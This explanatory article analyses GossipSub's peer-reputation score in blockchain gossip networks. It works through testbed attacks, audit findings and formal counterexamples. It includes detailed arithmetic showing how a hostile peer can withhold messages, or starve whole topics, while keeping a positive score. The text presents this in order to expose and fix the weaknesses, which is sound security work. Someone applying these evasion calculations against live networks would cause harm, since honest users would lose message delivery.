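# Peer Scores as Proxies: How a Reputation Score Can Be Gamed While Delivery Fails

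## How a peer score works and what it stands for

A peer-to-peer network is a group of computers that pass data among themselves without a central server. Each computer is a peer. It connects to some of the others, called its neighbours, and learns about the rest of the network only through them. Anyone can join an open network, so some neighbours may be broken, overloaded or hostile. A common defence is the peer score, a number that a peer computes for each neighbour from its own observations. The peer keeps neighbours with high scores and drops those with low ones.

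The designer of such a network wants messages to arrive. The score is a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that the software rewards instead, and it can stay high while delivery fails.

A well-documented case is GossipSub, a message protocol that engineers at Protocol Labs built for the blockchains Filecoin, a market for data storage, and Ethereum, a platform for running programs. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized by exchanging new entries, and entries that arrive late can split it into rival versions. In *GossipSub*, Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues (2020) presented the protocol and its score function as resistant to every attack they had considered. In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022) showed that under Ethereum's settings a peer could forward nothing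 on a topic and still keep a positive score.

### Why peers do not send everything to everyone

The simplest way to spread a message is flooding, where every peer forwards every new message to all its neighbours. Flooding is hard to sabotage because the message travels along every path, and one path without attackers is enough to deliver it. But it also wastes bandwidth. Bitcoin uses flooding, and Vyzovitis and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 44% of its traffic was redundant. They put the traffic of a publicly reachable Bitcoin node at up to 350 gigabytes a month.

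GossipSub reduces this overhead by limiting who gets full messages. It divides traffic into topics, named channels to which peers subscribe. Filecoin's design, for instance, has one topic for transactions and one for blocks, which are batches of transactions. Within a topic, each peer exchanges full messages with only a few neighbours, called its mesh. The default target is six mesh neighbours, according to the reference implementation's documentation on pkg.go.dev. A peer with fewer than five adds more (grafting), and a peer with more than twelve removes some (pruning). According to *What is Publish/Subscribe*, an introduction from libp2p, the open-source project behind GossipSub, a larger mesh delivers messages faster and copes better when peers leave, but creates more duplicate copies.

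Neighbours outside the mesh get only gossip. Once a second, at an event called the heartbeat, a peer sends the identifiers of messages it has recently seen to six of these neighbours, chosen at random, or to a quarter of them if that is more. A neighbour that finds an unfamiliar identifier can ask for the full message. Filecoin's *GossipSub*, the part of the network's specification that requires every full node to run the protocol, calls the mesh "eager push" and gossip "lazy pull".

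The saving makes each withheld message more harmful. Suppose a peer has 50 neighbours and 40 of them withhold messages. Under flooding, the other ten still deliver. With a mesh of six drawn at random from the 50, there is about a 24% chance that all six are withholders, in which case the peer receives nothing through its mesh. It may still get the messages through gossip, but later and less reliably. Vyzovitis and colleagues put the chance that a message's gossip misses a peer in all three rounds at 0.75³, or 42%. Delivery therefore depends heavily on which six neighbours are in the mesh, and GossipSub uses the score to choose them.

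### The goal, and how much of it one peer can see

Kumar and colleagues state the goal of the honest peers as "the rapid, on-demand, total dissemination of uncorrupted data, with low overhead". That means every subscriber should get every message, intact and soon, without flooding. Blockchains have specific deadlines for this; when the designers wrote, a Filecoin block had to arrive within 6 seconds and an Ethereum block within 12.

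This is a property of the whole network, but a single peer sees only its own connections. The peer can record which neighbour delivered a message first, which ones delivered it shortly afterwards, and whether the message was valid. It can check whether a neighbour sent a message that the neighbour had advertised in gossip. It also knows each neighbour's internet address.

A peer cannot observe what a neighbour sends to anyone else. It cannot count the messages that never reached it by any route, because it has no list of what it should have received. When a neighbour fails to deliver a message, the peer cannot determine whether the neighbour dropped it or never had it. The peer also cannot determine whether ten neighbours are run by ten people or by one. Designers therefore have to use proxies for the missing facts. The most important is an expected message rate for each topic. A neighbour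 that delivers well below that rate is presumably dropping messages.

The designers knew of one attack that exploits this gap, which they call a censorship attack. Hostile peers forward every message except those of one victim. Vyzovitis and colleagues concede that monitoring and scoring can hardly detect this, because the attackers build up score by forwarding all the other traffic. They use other parts of the protocol to counter it, mainly by letting a publisher send its own new messages to many neighbours at once.

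### The terms of the score

Version 1.1 of GossipSub computes a neighbour's score as follows.

```
score = cap( sum over topics t of  tw(t) × [ w1·P1 + w2·P2 + w3·P3 + w3b·P3b + w4·P4 ] )
        + w5·P5 + w6·P6 + w7·P7
```

Each P is an indicator that the peer derives from counters, which are running tallies of one observed behaviour. Each w is a weight. The five indicators in brackets exist separately for every topic, and tw(t) is the weight of topic t as a whole. The function cap(x) returns x or the topic cap, whichever is smaller, and a topic cap of zero means no limit. The last three indicators are global. In the code they work like this:

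| Term | What the peer records | How it enters the score | Sign of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, time in mesh | Time since the neighbour joined the mesh | In proportion, up to a limit | + |
| P2, first deliveries | Valid messages that this neighbour delivered first | In proportion, up to a limit | + |
| P3, mesh delivery deficit | Messages that a mesh neighbour delivered first or nearly first | Square of the shortfall below a threshold; zero above it | − |
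| P3b, mesh failure | Squared shortfalls at the moments of past prunes | In proportion | − |
| P4, invalid messages | Invalid messages from this neighbour | Square of the count | − |
| P5, application score | Any number the application assigns | In proportion | + |
| P6, shared address | Peers connected from the same internet address | Square of the surplus over a threshold | − |
| P7, misbehaviour | Attempts to rejoin the mesh too early; advertised messages that never came | Square of the excess over a threshold | − |

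P1 and P2 are the only terms that reward behaviour the protocol itself observes. P1 favours established neighbours over a sudden crowd of new ones, and P2 favours fast delivery. P3 targets withholding most directly. It counts a delivery only within a short time window after the peer has validated the message, because otherwise a neighbour could raise its tally by sending back messages it had just received. The penalty starts only after the neighbour has spent a set time in the mesh, which gives newcomers a grace period. Without P3b, a neighbour removed from the mesh for under-delivery would immediately escape the penalty, because P3 stops applying once a neighbour leaves.

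The application sets P5, which a blockchain could use to favour peers that have money at stake. P6 partly defends against one party running many identities, but it works only if those identities share an address. The designers' 2020 equation does not yet include P7. libp2p's Rust version adds a further penalty for neighbours that are slow to accept messages.

Most counters decay. At a fixed interval, one second by default, the peer multiplies each of these counters by a factor between 0 and 1, so recent conduct weighs more than old conduct. If r new events arrive per interval and the factor is d, the counter settles at r·d/(1 − d) just after each decay, which is 9r when d = 0.9. The peer resets a counter to zero when it falls below a threshold, 0.01 by default.

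The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so a shortfall of ten messages lowers a neighbour's score a hundred times as much as a shortfall of one. A neighbour slightly under the threshold loses almost nothing.

The topic cap limits only gains, and total penalties have no floor. However, the peer adds up all topics before applying the cap, so a penalty in one topic must exceed the combined bonuses from every other topic before the total turns negative. Such a sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a good signal can offset a bad one.

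Each application chooses its own values for the GossipSub score parameters. Kumar and colleagues note that the specification fixes the sign of each weight and gives ranges for some parameters, but offers no advice on topic weights or the topic cap. GossipSub therefore defines a family of score functions, and a claim about one network's settings may not hold for another's.

### What the score decides

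The most important score threshold is zero. At each heartbeat, a peer prunes every mesh neighbour with a negative score. By default, the pruned neighbour must wait a minute before trying to rejoin, and trying sooner adds to its P7. When the mesh grows too large, the peer by default keeps at least the four highest-scoring neighbours and fills the remaining places at random, but it makes sure that it opened at least two of the kept connections itself. It does this because an attacker can easily open many connections to a victim but has a harder time getting the victim to open one.

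The documentation on pkg.go.dev defines five further thresholds, and the application sets all of them:

- Below the gossip threshold, which is negative, the peer stops exchanging gossip with the neighbour.
- Below the publish threshold, at least as low, it no longer includes the neighbour when it sends its own new messages beyond the mesh.
- Below the graylist threshold, lower still or equal, it ignores the neighbour's messages altogether.
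- A neighbour that suggests new contacts needs a score above a positive threshold before the peer will use them. Ordinary peers are not supposed to reach it; it is meant for trusted entry points to the network.
- If the median score in the mesh falls below a small positive threshold, the peer grafts a couple of neighbours with above-median scores. This check runs once a minute, and its purpose is to get a peer out of a mesh full of mediocre or hostile neighbours.

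Peers never share the scores they give each other. Sharing them would create a reputation system, and Vyzovitis and colleagues wanted to avoid the attacks that come with one, such as colluding peers who vouch for each other. Each peer therefore has to detect a bad neighbour on its own, so a neighbour can withhold messages from one peer and keep a good score with another that it serves well.

In libp2p's code, a peer that loses contact with a neighbour keeps its record of that neighbour for a set period if the neighbour's score was zero or less, and the penalties do not decay during that time. A neighbour that reconnects under the same identity within that period therefore still has its penalties.

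### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, peer A scores its mesh neighbour B on a single topic that carries two messages a second. The topic weight is 1, the topic cap is 20 and the global terms are zero. P1 counts minutes in the mesh, up to 20, with weight 0.1. P2 has weight 0.5. P3 has a threshold of 10, and P3 and P3b each have weight −0.25. The two delivery counters are multiplied by 0.9 each second.

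B has been in the mesh for over 20 minutes and forwards everything promptly. Its mesh delivery counter has settled at 9 × 2 = 18, well above the threshold, so P3 is zero. B is one of six mesh neighbours and delivers about one message in six first, which puts its first-delivery counter at 3. The score is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

Then B stops forwarding completely.

| Seconds since B stopped | Mesh delivery counter | First-delivery counter | From P1 | From P2 | From P3 | Score |
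|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 10.63 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
| 9 | 6.97 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 0.58 | −2.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 6.28 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 0.52 | −3.47 | −0.94 |

After ten seconds and twenty withheld messages, B's score is negative, and A prunes B at the next heartbeat. If A prunes it immediately, A adds the squared shortfall, 3.72² or 13.87, to P3b. B loses its bonus for time in the mesh, P3 no longer applies, and the score drops to 0.52 − 3.47, or about −2.9. If P3b decays by 1% a second and B earns nothing, the penalty takes about twelve minutes to disappear.

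So far the score works as its designers intended, but B's operator could avoid pruning by being more careful. If B forwards five of every nine messages, its mesh delivery counter settles at exactly 10 and P3 stays at zero. B can forward even fewer if it uses its bonus of 2 for time in the mesh to offset a penalty. A counter of about 7.2 gives a penalty of 2, so B can withhold about 60% of all messages indefinitely without A pruning it, even if B is never the first to deliver a message.

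### Goodhart's law

This example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, both in the 1990s. It also notes that attempts to express the law mathematically are recent.

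*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the form depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. The limits on P1 and P2 and the topic cap are perhaps a crude response to such gaps, since they limit how much an inflated signal can add to the score.

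The most useful account for peer scores is the informal one in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so accepts everything whose measure M is above some cut-off. A GossipSub peer is very close to this regulator, with the score as M and zero as the cut-off. The paper describes four ways the link between M and G can break. The peer-scoring examples below are invented unless a source is named.

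In the **regressional** variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for luck. A neighbour with many first deliveries is probably good, but it is probably also lucky or close to this week's busiest publishers. If true quality and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a neighbour four points above the average score is on average only two points above average in quality, even though no one has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, since the top scorer is still the best choice.

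In the **extremal** variant, the link between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Among ordinary peers, those with more first deliveries have faster connections and give better service. But if a few extremely well-connected machines deliver nearly every message first, and peers everywhere fill their meshes with those machines, delivery is very fast until one of them fails. Much of the network then stops receiving messages at the same time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate.

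In the **causal** case, the regulator intervenes on the measure itself, or on something tied to it, but this does not advance the goal. Long-standing mesh members tend to be reliable because unreliable ones get pruned. Suppose an operator notices this and shields all members from pruning for an hour so that they can build up time in the mesh. P1 rises for every member, but none becomes more reliable. Time in the mesh indicated reliability only because members had to survive pruning to accumulate it.

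In the **adversarial** case, someone else, with other aims, knows the measure and acts on it. Neighbour B in the worked example does this when it forwards just enough. Another example is an attack that Vyzovitis and colleagues call covert flash, in which hostile peers behave well until they have built up score, then all stop forwarding at once. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Something similar could happen in GossipSub. When a mesh neighbour is the first to deliver a valid message, libp2p's code raises both of that neighbour's delivery counters, whoever wrote the message. Where an application lets anyone publish valid messages with little effort, a neighbour could write a stream of its own, deliver each one first, and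 drop everyone else's.

The adversarial variant is the main concern in a network where attackers can make money, but it often works through the other variants. An attacker who finds behavior for which the score is a poor measure of delivery can adopt it deliberately, whereas honest peers would seldom behave that way.

### Bad counters and bad formulas

A score can fail because its counters don't record the facts that matter for delivery, or because its formula makes poor use of counters that do.

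The formula fails to penalise neighbour B, which forwards only five messages in nine. A's counter for B stands at 10, compared with 18 for honest neighbours, but B gets no penalty because the threshold is also 10. The formula fails in the 60% case too, where P3 registers the shortfall but the bonus for time in the mesh offsets it. A different formula over the same counters would catch both cases. It might have a higher threshold, or a rule that no bonus can offset a delivery deficit. These changes have drawbacks. With a threshold of 17, for example, an honest neighbour on a slow line starts to lose points, and so does every neighbour when the topic has a quiet hour.

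Suppose instead that B forwards everything except the messages of one publisher, who accounts for a twentieth of the traffic. B's mesh delivery counter falls from 18 to 17.1, its first-delivery counter from 3 to 2.85, and its score from 3.5 to about 3.4. A neighbour with a poor connection that loses one message in twenty at random has the same counters. No choice of weights, thresholds or caps can separate the two, because any formula gives equal scores for equal inputs. Yet the poor connection still lets through nearly all of the publisher's messages, while B forwards none of them. To tell the two apart, A would have to observe something new, such as a separate tally for each publisher. The stream of self-written messages is also a failure of the delivery counters, which do not record who wrote each message.

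An application can correct a bad formula by changing its settings, and sometimes by changing how the terms combine. A missing counter needs new code, and one peer cannot record some facts on its own, such as what a neighbour sends to third parties. Errors in the settings stay within the network that uses them, while a gap in the counters is present in every network that runs the protocol.

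## Testbed experiments and audits of GossipSub

In spring 2020, while Filecoin and Ethereum were integrating GossipSub 1.1, its designers attacked it in a testbed, a private network in which they controlled every peer. *Gossipsub-v1.1 Evaluation Report* (Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues, April 2020) describes nine attacks and compares version 1.1 with version 1.0, which had no peer score. The later paper by Vyzovitis and colleagues gives results for three of these attacks and adds a comparison with how Bitcoin and the original Ethereum spread messages.

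### How the tests worked

The designers tested the production code on more than 5,000 virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. A standard test had 1,000 honest peers, 100 of which published messages, and 4,000 hostile Sybil peers, which are many identities run by one party. Each honest peer could open 20 connections and each attacker 100, so the average honest peer had about 400 connections to attackers and 20 to honest peers. The designers regarded this as a worst case because real honest peers can open more connections.

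The publishers together sent 120 messages a second, far above the ten blocks a minute that Filecoin expected. Most tests lasted three minutes. Each peer had a target of eight mesh neighbours, and a peer with too many kept the six with the highest scores. Both numbers are higher than the defaults in the code, and the April evaluation advised Filecoin to adopt the tested values.

A protocol passed if it delivered every message to every honest peer within 6 seconds for Filecoin or 12 seconds for Ethereum. Version 1.1 delivered every message in all nine attacks. The table shows version 1.1's longest delays in the April tests, next to the share of deliveries that version 1.0 completed. An eclipse attack surrounds a peer with attackers that drop its traffic.

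| Attack | What the attackers did | Delivered by v1.0 | Longest delay, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse of one publisher | 1,000 attackers surrounded a single publisher | 99.6% | 0.6 s |
| Eclipse of the network | Surrounded all honest peers | 99.9% | 1.2 s |
| Eclipse of all publishers | Surrounded the 100 publishers only | 71% | about 0.4 s |
| Censorship | Forwarded everything except one publisher's messages | 99.9% | 1.1 s |
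| Degradation | Dropped 10%, 50% or 90% of messages at random | 99.9% or more | about 1 s |
| Cold boot | Joined at the same time as honest peers and dropped everything | 98.9% | 4–5 s |
| Covert flash | As in cold boot, but behaved well for the first two minutes | 99.4% | 3.5 s |
| Attack at dawn | Formed a mesh before the honest peers had connected to each other | 98.8% | 4.5 s |
| Shared addresses | Cold boot, with all attackers packed into 25 containers | same as cold boot | 0.8 s |

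In the first five attacks, honest peers had a minute to form meshes and build up scores before the attackers arrived. In the last four, they did not have that minute, and three of those four attacks caused the longest delays.

The later paper compared four protocols. "Plain" GossipSub lacks the score and the other defences. The Bitcoin column is for flooding over an assumed 133 connections per peer. Under the original Ethereum rule, a peer sends each message to 32 others, the square root of the number of peers.

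| Attack | GossipSub 1.1 | Plain GossipSub | Bitcoin | Original Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse of the network | 0.18 s | up to 50 s, about 10% lost | over 4 s | over 11 s |
| Cold boot | 1.2 s | up to 17 s, about 4% lost | 2.4 s | almost 6 s |
| Covert flash | about 1 s | over 15 s, some lost | over 6 s | over 6 s |

GossipSub also used far less bandwidth than flooding. In the cold boot test, it produced 153,000 duplicate messages, compared with 1.8 million for the Bitcoin method.

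The two sets of results agree on the ranking but not on the numbers. The longest delay under cold boot fell from 4–5 seconds in April to 1.2 seconds in the paper. In the eclipse of the whole network, the unprotected version lost about one delivery in 11,000 in April and about a tenth of all messages in the paper. The paper doesn't explain the change. The maximum acceptable delay for Ethereum also rose, from 3 seconds in April to 12 in the paper. In April, some messages exceeded the 3-second limit in three of the attacks, and the designers suggested that Ethereum relax it to 4 or 5 seconds.

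The designers reported no successful attack, even in extreme and unrealistic scenarios. They estimated that the attacks they tried would cost about $40,000 a month, based on renting 4,000 machines at $10 each. This seems a weak deterrent, since they also say such networks may carry hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Attackers with good scores

Delivery held up in all of these tests, but the score did not always identify the attackers. In the censorship and degradation tests the attackers earned positive scores, even when they dropped 90% of messages.

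The April settings explain why. The threshold for expected deliveries was 10, and the counter lost only 0.3% at each decay. If decay happened once a second, the default, a neighbour could hold its counter at 10 with one counted delivery every 33 seconds, while the publishers sent about 4,000 messages. So the main penalty for withholding didn't apply to a neighbour that forwarded even a tiny share of the traffic.

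The network's main protection was the rule that a peer keeps its six best-scoring mesh neighbours. The honest neighbours had arrived first and scored well, so the attackers got only a few places. Publishers also sent new messages to all their neighbours, and gossip filled gaps in delivery. The score was useful for ranking neighbours, but the cut-off at zero did little. When the attackers dropped only 10% of messages, their many connections made delivery faster.

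The covert flash test ended three minutes after the attackers stopped forwarding, too soon for the delivery penalty to act on an attacker with a full counter. At the decay rate above, a delivery counter at its limit of 400 takes about 20 minutes to fall to 10. The mesh recovered within two minutes when the designers switched on opportunistic grafting, a check that adds better neighbours when the median score in the mesh is low. Without it, the mesh had not fully recovered when the test ended. The designers ran this check every ten seconds but recommend once a minute for real networks, so recovery there could be slower.

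### What the auditors found

In a March 2020 audit of Ethereum's design, *Ethereum 2.0 Specifications*, the security firm Least Authority calculated that an attacker would need about 37 requests to take all 12 places in a victim's mesh. GossipSub had no score yet, and the calculation relied on the protocol pruning neighbours at random. The reviewers suggested keeping old or fast connections instead, which is roughly what the score later did.

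Least Authority's reviewers also raised a problem of incentives. Relaying other people's messages uses bandwidth, so a self-interested operator will do it only when it helps their own messages get through. This could leave relaying to altruistic operators. The reviewers marked the issue unresolved and noted that Ethereum was considering reputation and scoring systems. They weren't very worried about a few peers that forward too little, because gossip networks generally work despite them.

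Protocol Labs then hired the same firm to audit version 1.1. Least Authority's *Protocol Labs*, its summary of the audit that it completed in June 2020, praises the April tests but calls peer scoring a high-risk area. The auditors built their own test harness and spent much of their time trying to game the score. They report two main problems:

- **Lopsided scores.** Node A could rate node B very highly while B was almost neutral about A. In simulations, many peers came to favour the same few nodes, which then attracted a large share of the traffic. The network became more centralized even though no one was attacking it.
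- **Patient attackers.** A group of attackers could work together over a long period, never break a protocol rule, and end up as the majority of a victim's contacts. They could then eclipse the victim. The auditors say this was possible only when several conditions coincided.

The second finding matters more for the claim that GossipSub resisted every attack. The designers' covert flash attackers also behaved well at first, but only for two minutes, and they targeted the whole network. Under the auditors' fix, a peer adds another peer to its mesh only if it has room or started the graft itself. This limits how attackers enter the mesh without changing the score formula, which makes sense if the attackers' good scores are genuine until they attack.

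The auditors also recorded problems in their own copy of the code. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / leastauthority/go-libp2p-pubsub issues and pull requests* lists one titled "slightly smarter sybils avoid colocation penalty" and another that calls this shared-address penalty powerless against IPv6, the newer and much larger system of internet addresses. The penalty had completely defeated the attack in the designers' test, but the attackers there did not try to spread out across addresses.

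A year later, the Ethereum Foundation funded a three-month review of the four main programs that run Ethereum's new consensus layer. Aumasson, Kolegov and Stathopoulou (2021), in *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients*, reported more than 35 issues, none of which appeared to be of high severity. They presented no working attack on the score, but they were concerned that developers had calculated its weights from theory and set its thresholds by rule of thumb. The team behind Lighthouse, one of the four programs, had derived its values from assumptions about delays, duplicates, message rates and topic sizes, and described them as initial values that would probably change with more simulation.

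Aumasson and colleagues saw a risk in both ways of choosing such numbers. Values from theory may not match the real network, and values that developers fit to past behaviour may assume that peers will keep behaving as before, which an attacker has every reason not to do. The reviewers accepted that simulations had supported the design, but doubted that this was enough against an adversary.

A later report to an audit competition on Immunefi, a platform that pays people to find software flaws, describes a simpler error in the deployed settings of Nimbus, also one of the four programs. On all but two of its topics, the penalty for invalid messages had a weight of zero, so a peer could send them without losing any score. The testbed used a weight of −99 for that penalty, so the designers' results do not cover this case.

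### The limits of a fixed list of attacks

A testbed is good at measuring delivery when thousands of peers run the real code and all the defences operate together. An analysis of the score alone would show that attackers dropped 90% of messages and kept positive scores, but not that the network still delivered everything. The April tests are strong evidence that GossipSub 1.1, with the tested settings, can survive a large number of attackers who behave in the listed ways.

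The testbed experiments are much weaker evidence about other attackers. Every hostile peer followed a script that the designers had written, such as dropping all messages or half of them at random. None of them estimated its own score and adjusted how much it forwarded, as neighbour B's operator could in the worked example. Real attackers can also vary what they withhold by topic, by victim and over time, so they have far more possible strategies than anyone can test on a cluster. In April Vyzovitis and colleagues were still looking for a breaking point, mainly by raising the ratio of attackers to honest peers. Raising that ratio tests how many attackers of a known type the network can withstand, but would not uncover a new type.

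Some conditions were also simpler than in a real network. Every link had nearly the same delay. Least Authority recommended further simulations with more realistic delays and an attacker that tries to get around the publishers' flooding, as well as a closer look at lopsided scores.

The designers ran only one topic, while Ethereum expected to start with about 70. This was the most important simplification for the score formula because there were no bonuses from other topics to offset a penalty.

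Under the April settings, a mesh neighbour that goes completely silent eventually gets a delivery penalty of 0.25 × 0.25 × 10² = 6.25 points, where the first factor is the topic weight. It loses its bonus for first deliveries at the same time, and its bonus for time in the mesh can't exceed 2.43 points. Its score therefore turns negative, and the peer correctly prunes it.

Now suppose a second topic has the same settings and traffic. The neighbour stays silent in the first topic but keeps a first-delivery counter of 38 in the second. That earns it 0.25 × 0.664 × 38, or about 6.3 points, enough to cancel the whole penalty. With decay once a second, it needs to be first with only one message every three seconds to keep the counter there, out of roughly 370 published in that time. The peer would keep this silent neighbour in its mesh for the first topic indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues later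 found failures of this kind under Ethereum's actual settings, using a theorem prover instead of a testbed.

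## Machine-checked proof: withholding messages with a positive score

GossipSub's designers measured whether messages arrive under nine scripted attacks. Kumar and colleagues asked a narrower question about every possible history of behaviour: whether a peer's score falls when the peer misbehaves. They modelled the protocol mathematically, defined four properties its score should have, and tried to prove or refute each one with a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Ethereum's settings failed two of the properties, while Filecoin's passed all four even though they never penalise a peer for withholding messages.

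The work dates from 2022, and Kumar and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024.

### A model that runs

The prover is called ACL2s, and its users write definitions in a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each definition can be run as a program, and ACL2s can also prove theorems about it. ACL2s accepts a function only after proving that it always finishes and returns a result of the declared type.

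The model covers the whole written specification of GossipSub in 5,877 lines, with 189 definitions and 155 explicit theorems and properties. It represents a peer by its meshes, stored messages, counters for each neighbour and the resulting scores. A transition function takes a peer's state and an event, such as an arriving message or a heartbeat, and returns the new state. The application's settings are in a separate table, so a user can switch from Ethereum to Filecoin by replacing it.

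Earlier studies of gossip protocols mostly used model checkers, which explore the possible states of a simplified system. Model checking doesn't suit GossipSub because its counters can take infinitely many values. Plain simulation is also slow. On a laptop, simulating ten seconds of Ethereum traffic among 300 honest peers took 108 seconds, and the time rises steeply with the number of peers.

A proof about a model is only useful if the model matches the real protocol. Kumar and colleagues checked this in three ways. They rewrote all the tests of the Go implementation, libp2p's main version of GossipSub, as tests or theorems in the model. They logged runs of the Go code and confirmed that the logs had the form the model requires. They also turned counterexamples from the model into tests for the Go code, which behaved as predicted. GossipSub's developers later endorsed the model as a formal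 specification of the protocol.

ACL2s can search for values that violate a claim, but here the search needed a good deal of human help. *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) explains that random values would seldom produce an interesting case, so the researchers wrote their own generators. These gave a peer delivery counters of 0 or 1 in some topics and between 301 and 400 in others, with no invalid messages, because the penalty for those would outweigh the rest of the score. The researchers therefore already suspected that good conduct in one topic could offset bad conduct in another, and ACL2s found exact numbers for which it does.

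### The four properties

GossipSub's specification does not list the properties that the score must satisfy. Kumar and colleagues derived four from the designers' descriptions, and the GossipSub developers and the Ethereum Foundation endorsed them. Below, S_t(q) is peer q's score for topic t, including the topic weight, and S(q) is its overall score after the topic cap and the global terms. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some later moment".

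```
Property 1:  G( S_t(q) ≤ 0 )  ⇒  F( S(q) ≤ 0 )
Property 2:  S(q′) < S(q)   if q′ differs from q only in having worse bad-behaviour counters
Property 3:  S(q′) ≥ S(q)   if q′ differs from q only in having better good-behaviour counters
Property 4:  S(q′) = S(q)   if q′ and q have the same indicators
```

In words:

- **Property 1.** If a peer's score in some topic stays at zero or below, its overall score eventually drops to zero or below.
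- **Property 2.** A larger delivery shortfall, more invalid messages or more of the other recorded misbehaviour lowers a peer's score.
- **Property 3.** More time in the mesh, more first deliveries or more mesh deliveries never lowers a peer's score, once the peer has been in the mesh longer than the grace period.
- **Property 4.** Peers with identical records get identical scores.

Kumar and colleagues' printed formulas for Properties 2 and 3 compare scores within one topic, but their wording of Property 2 and its ACL2s definition compare overall scores, as above. This matters because the topic cap applies only to the overall score.

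Property 4 holds for all settings. The proof is simple because the score is a function of the indicators, so the same indicators always give the same score. This is fair only in a limited sense, since it guarantees equal scores for the two neighbours in the earlier example, where one drops a single publisher's messages and the other loses the same share at random.

The two papers differ on Property 3. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested it for Ethereum's settings and found no violation, and wrote that three of the four properties have counterexamples under some settings. In 2023, they reported a manual proof that Property 3 holds for all settings. The later claim is plausible because time in the mesh and first deliveries never have negative weights, more mesh deliveries can only shrink a shortfall, and a cap can't turn a rise into a fall. The extra condition is needed because of the grace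 period. A peer that delivers too little loses points when the period ends, so without the condition, more time in the mesh could lower its score.

Properties 1 and 2 fail for Ethereum's settings. GossipSub keeps a separate mesh for each topic but uses one overall score to decide membership of them all. Kumar and colleagues give the example of peer B, which depends on A for messages in a red topic and a blue one. If A serves only the blue topic, B should drop A from the red mesh and look for a better peer, but GossipSub can't remove A from one mesh alone. A defender of Ethereum's settings could object that Property 1 is too strict, because a negative score removes a peer from every mesh, and a peer that is weak in one topic and excellent in thirty others seems worth keeping. That objection supports pruning by topic, since A is still no use to B in the red mesh.

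### A peer that starves two topics

The counterexample to Property 1 has five topics. One carries blocks, three "subnet" topics each carry a share of the votes that Ethereum's participants cast on blocks, and an "aggregate" topic carries bundles of those votes. A peer delivers almost nothing in the aggregate topic and subnet 2 but serves the block topic and the other two subnets well.

| Topic | Topic weight | P1, time in mesh | P2, first deliveries | P3 and P3b, squared shortfall (each) | Topic score |
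|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.8 | 147 | 23 | 0 | 22.21 |
| Aggregate | 0.5 | 42 | 0 | 81 | −4.50 |
| Subnet 1 | 1/3 | 14.1 | 24 | 0 | 7.80 |
| Subnet 2 | 1/3 | 4.2 | 0 | 1 | −25.00 |
| Subnet 3 | 1/3 | 13.5 | 24 | 0 | 7.78 |
| **Total** | | | | | **8.29** |

Time in the mesh has a weight of 0.0324 in every topic. First deliveries of blocks have a weight of 1, so the block score is

```
0.8 × (0.0324 × 147 + 1 × 23) = 22.21
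```

In subnet 2 the peer's delivery counter is 1 and the threshold is 2. Both delivery penalties have a weight of −37.55 there, which gives

```
1/3 × (0.0324 × 4.2 − 37.55 × 1 − 37.55 × 1) = −24.99
```

The settings table in the paper rounds the subnet weight to 0.33, but the printed scores require exactly a third.

In the aggregate topic the counter is also 1 but the threshold is 10, so the peer withholds about 90% of the messages needed to meet the threshold. This lowers its score by only 4.5 points because the delivery penalties there have a weight of −0.064. A shortfall of one message in a subnet lowers the score more than five times as much as a shortfall of nine in the aggregate topic.

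The total is positive, so the peer stays in every mesh, including the two where it withholds messages. Its score never turns negative if its behaviour doesn't change. The designers could not have found this failure in their testbed because it had only one topic.

The model gives this peer a lower score than it would have in practice, because it applies P3b as well as P3. The peer has no recorded mesh failures, so it has never been pruned, and in the Go code P3b grows only when a peer is pruned. Without P3b, the aggregate score would be −1.91, the subnet 2 score −12.47 and the total 23.41. The flaw therefore does not depend on the double penalty, and is larger without it.

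### How many topics a peer can starve

Ethereum has far more than three subnets, and each subnet's topic weight is one divided by their number. Adding subnets makes each one cheaper to starve, while the peer still earns the full bonus for blocks. Kumar and colleagues express the limit as an inequality: a peer can starve topics as long as the points it earns elsewhere exceed the penalties. With T subnets, of which the peer starves s, this condition becomes

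```
B + A + g × (T − s)/T − p × s/T > 0

so   s < T × (B + A + g) / (g + p)
```

B and A are the scores for blocks and aggregates. The letter g is the bonus in a subnet where the peer delivers messages, and p is the penalty in a subnet where it withholds them, both before the topic weight is applied.

A cautious estimate leaves out all bonuses for time in the mesh and keeps the aggregate topic starved, as in the counterexample. Then B is 0.8 × 23 = 18.4, A is −5.18, g is 0.95 × 24 = 22.8 and p is 2 × 37.55 = 75.1. The peer can starve fewer than 0.368 × T subnets. There must be at least three subnets for it to starve one, and with Ethereum's 64 it can starve up to 23.

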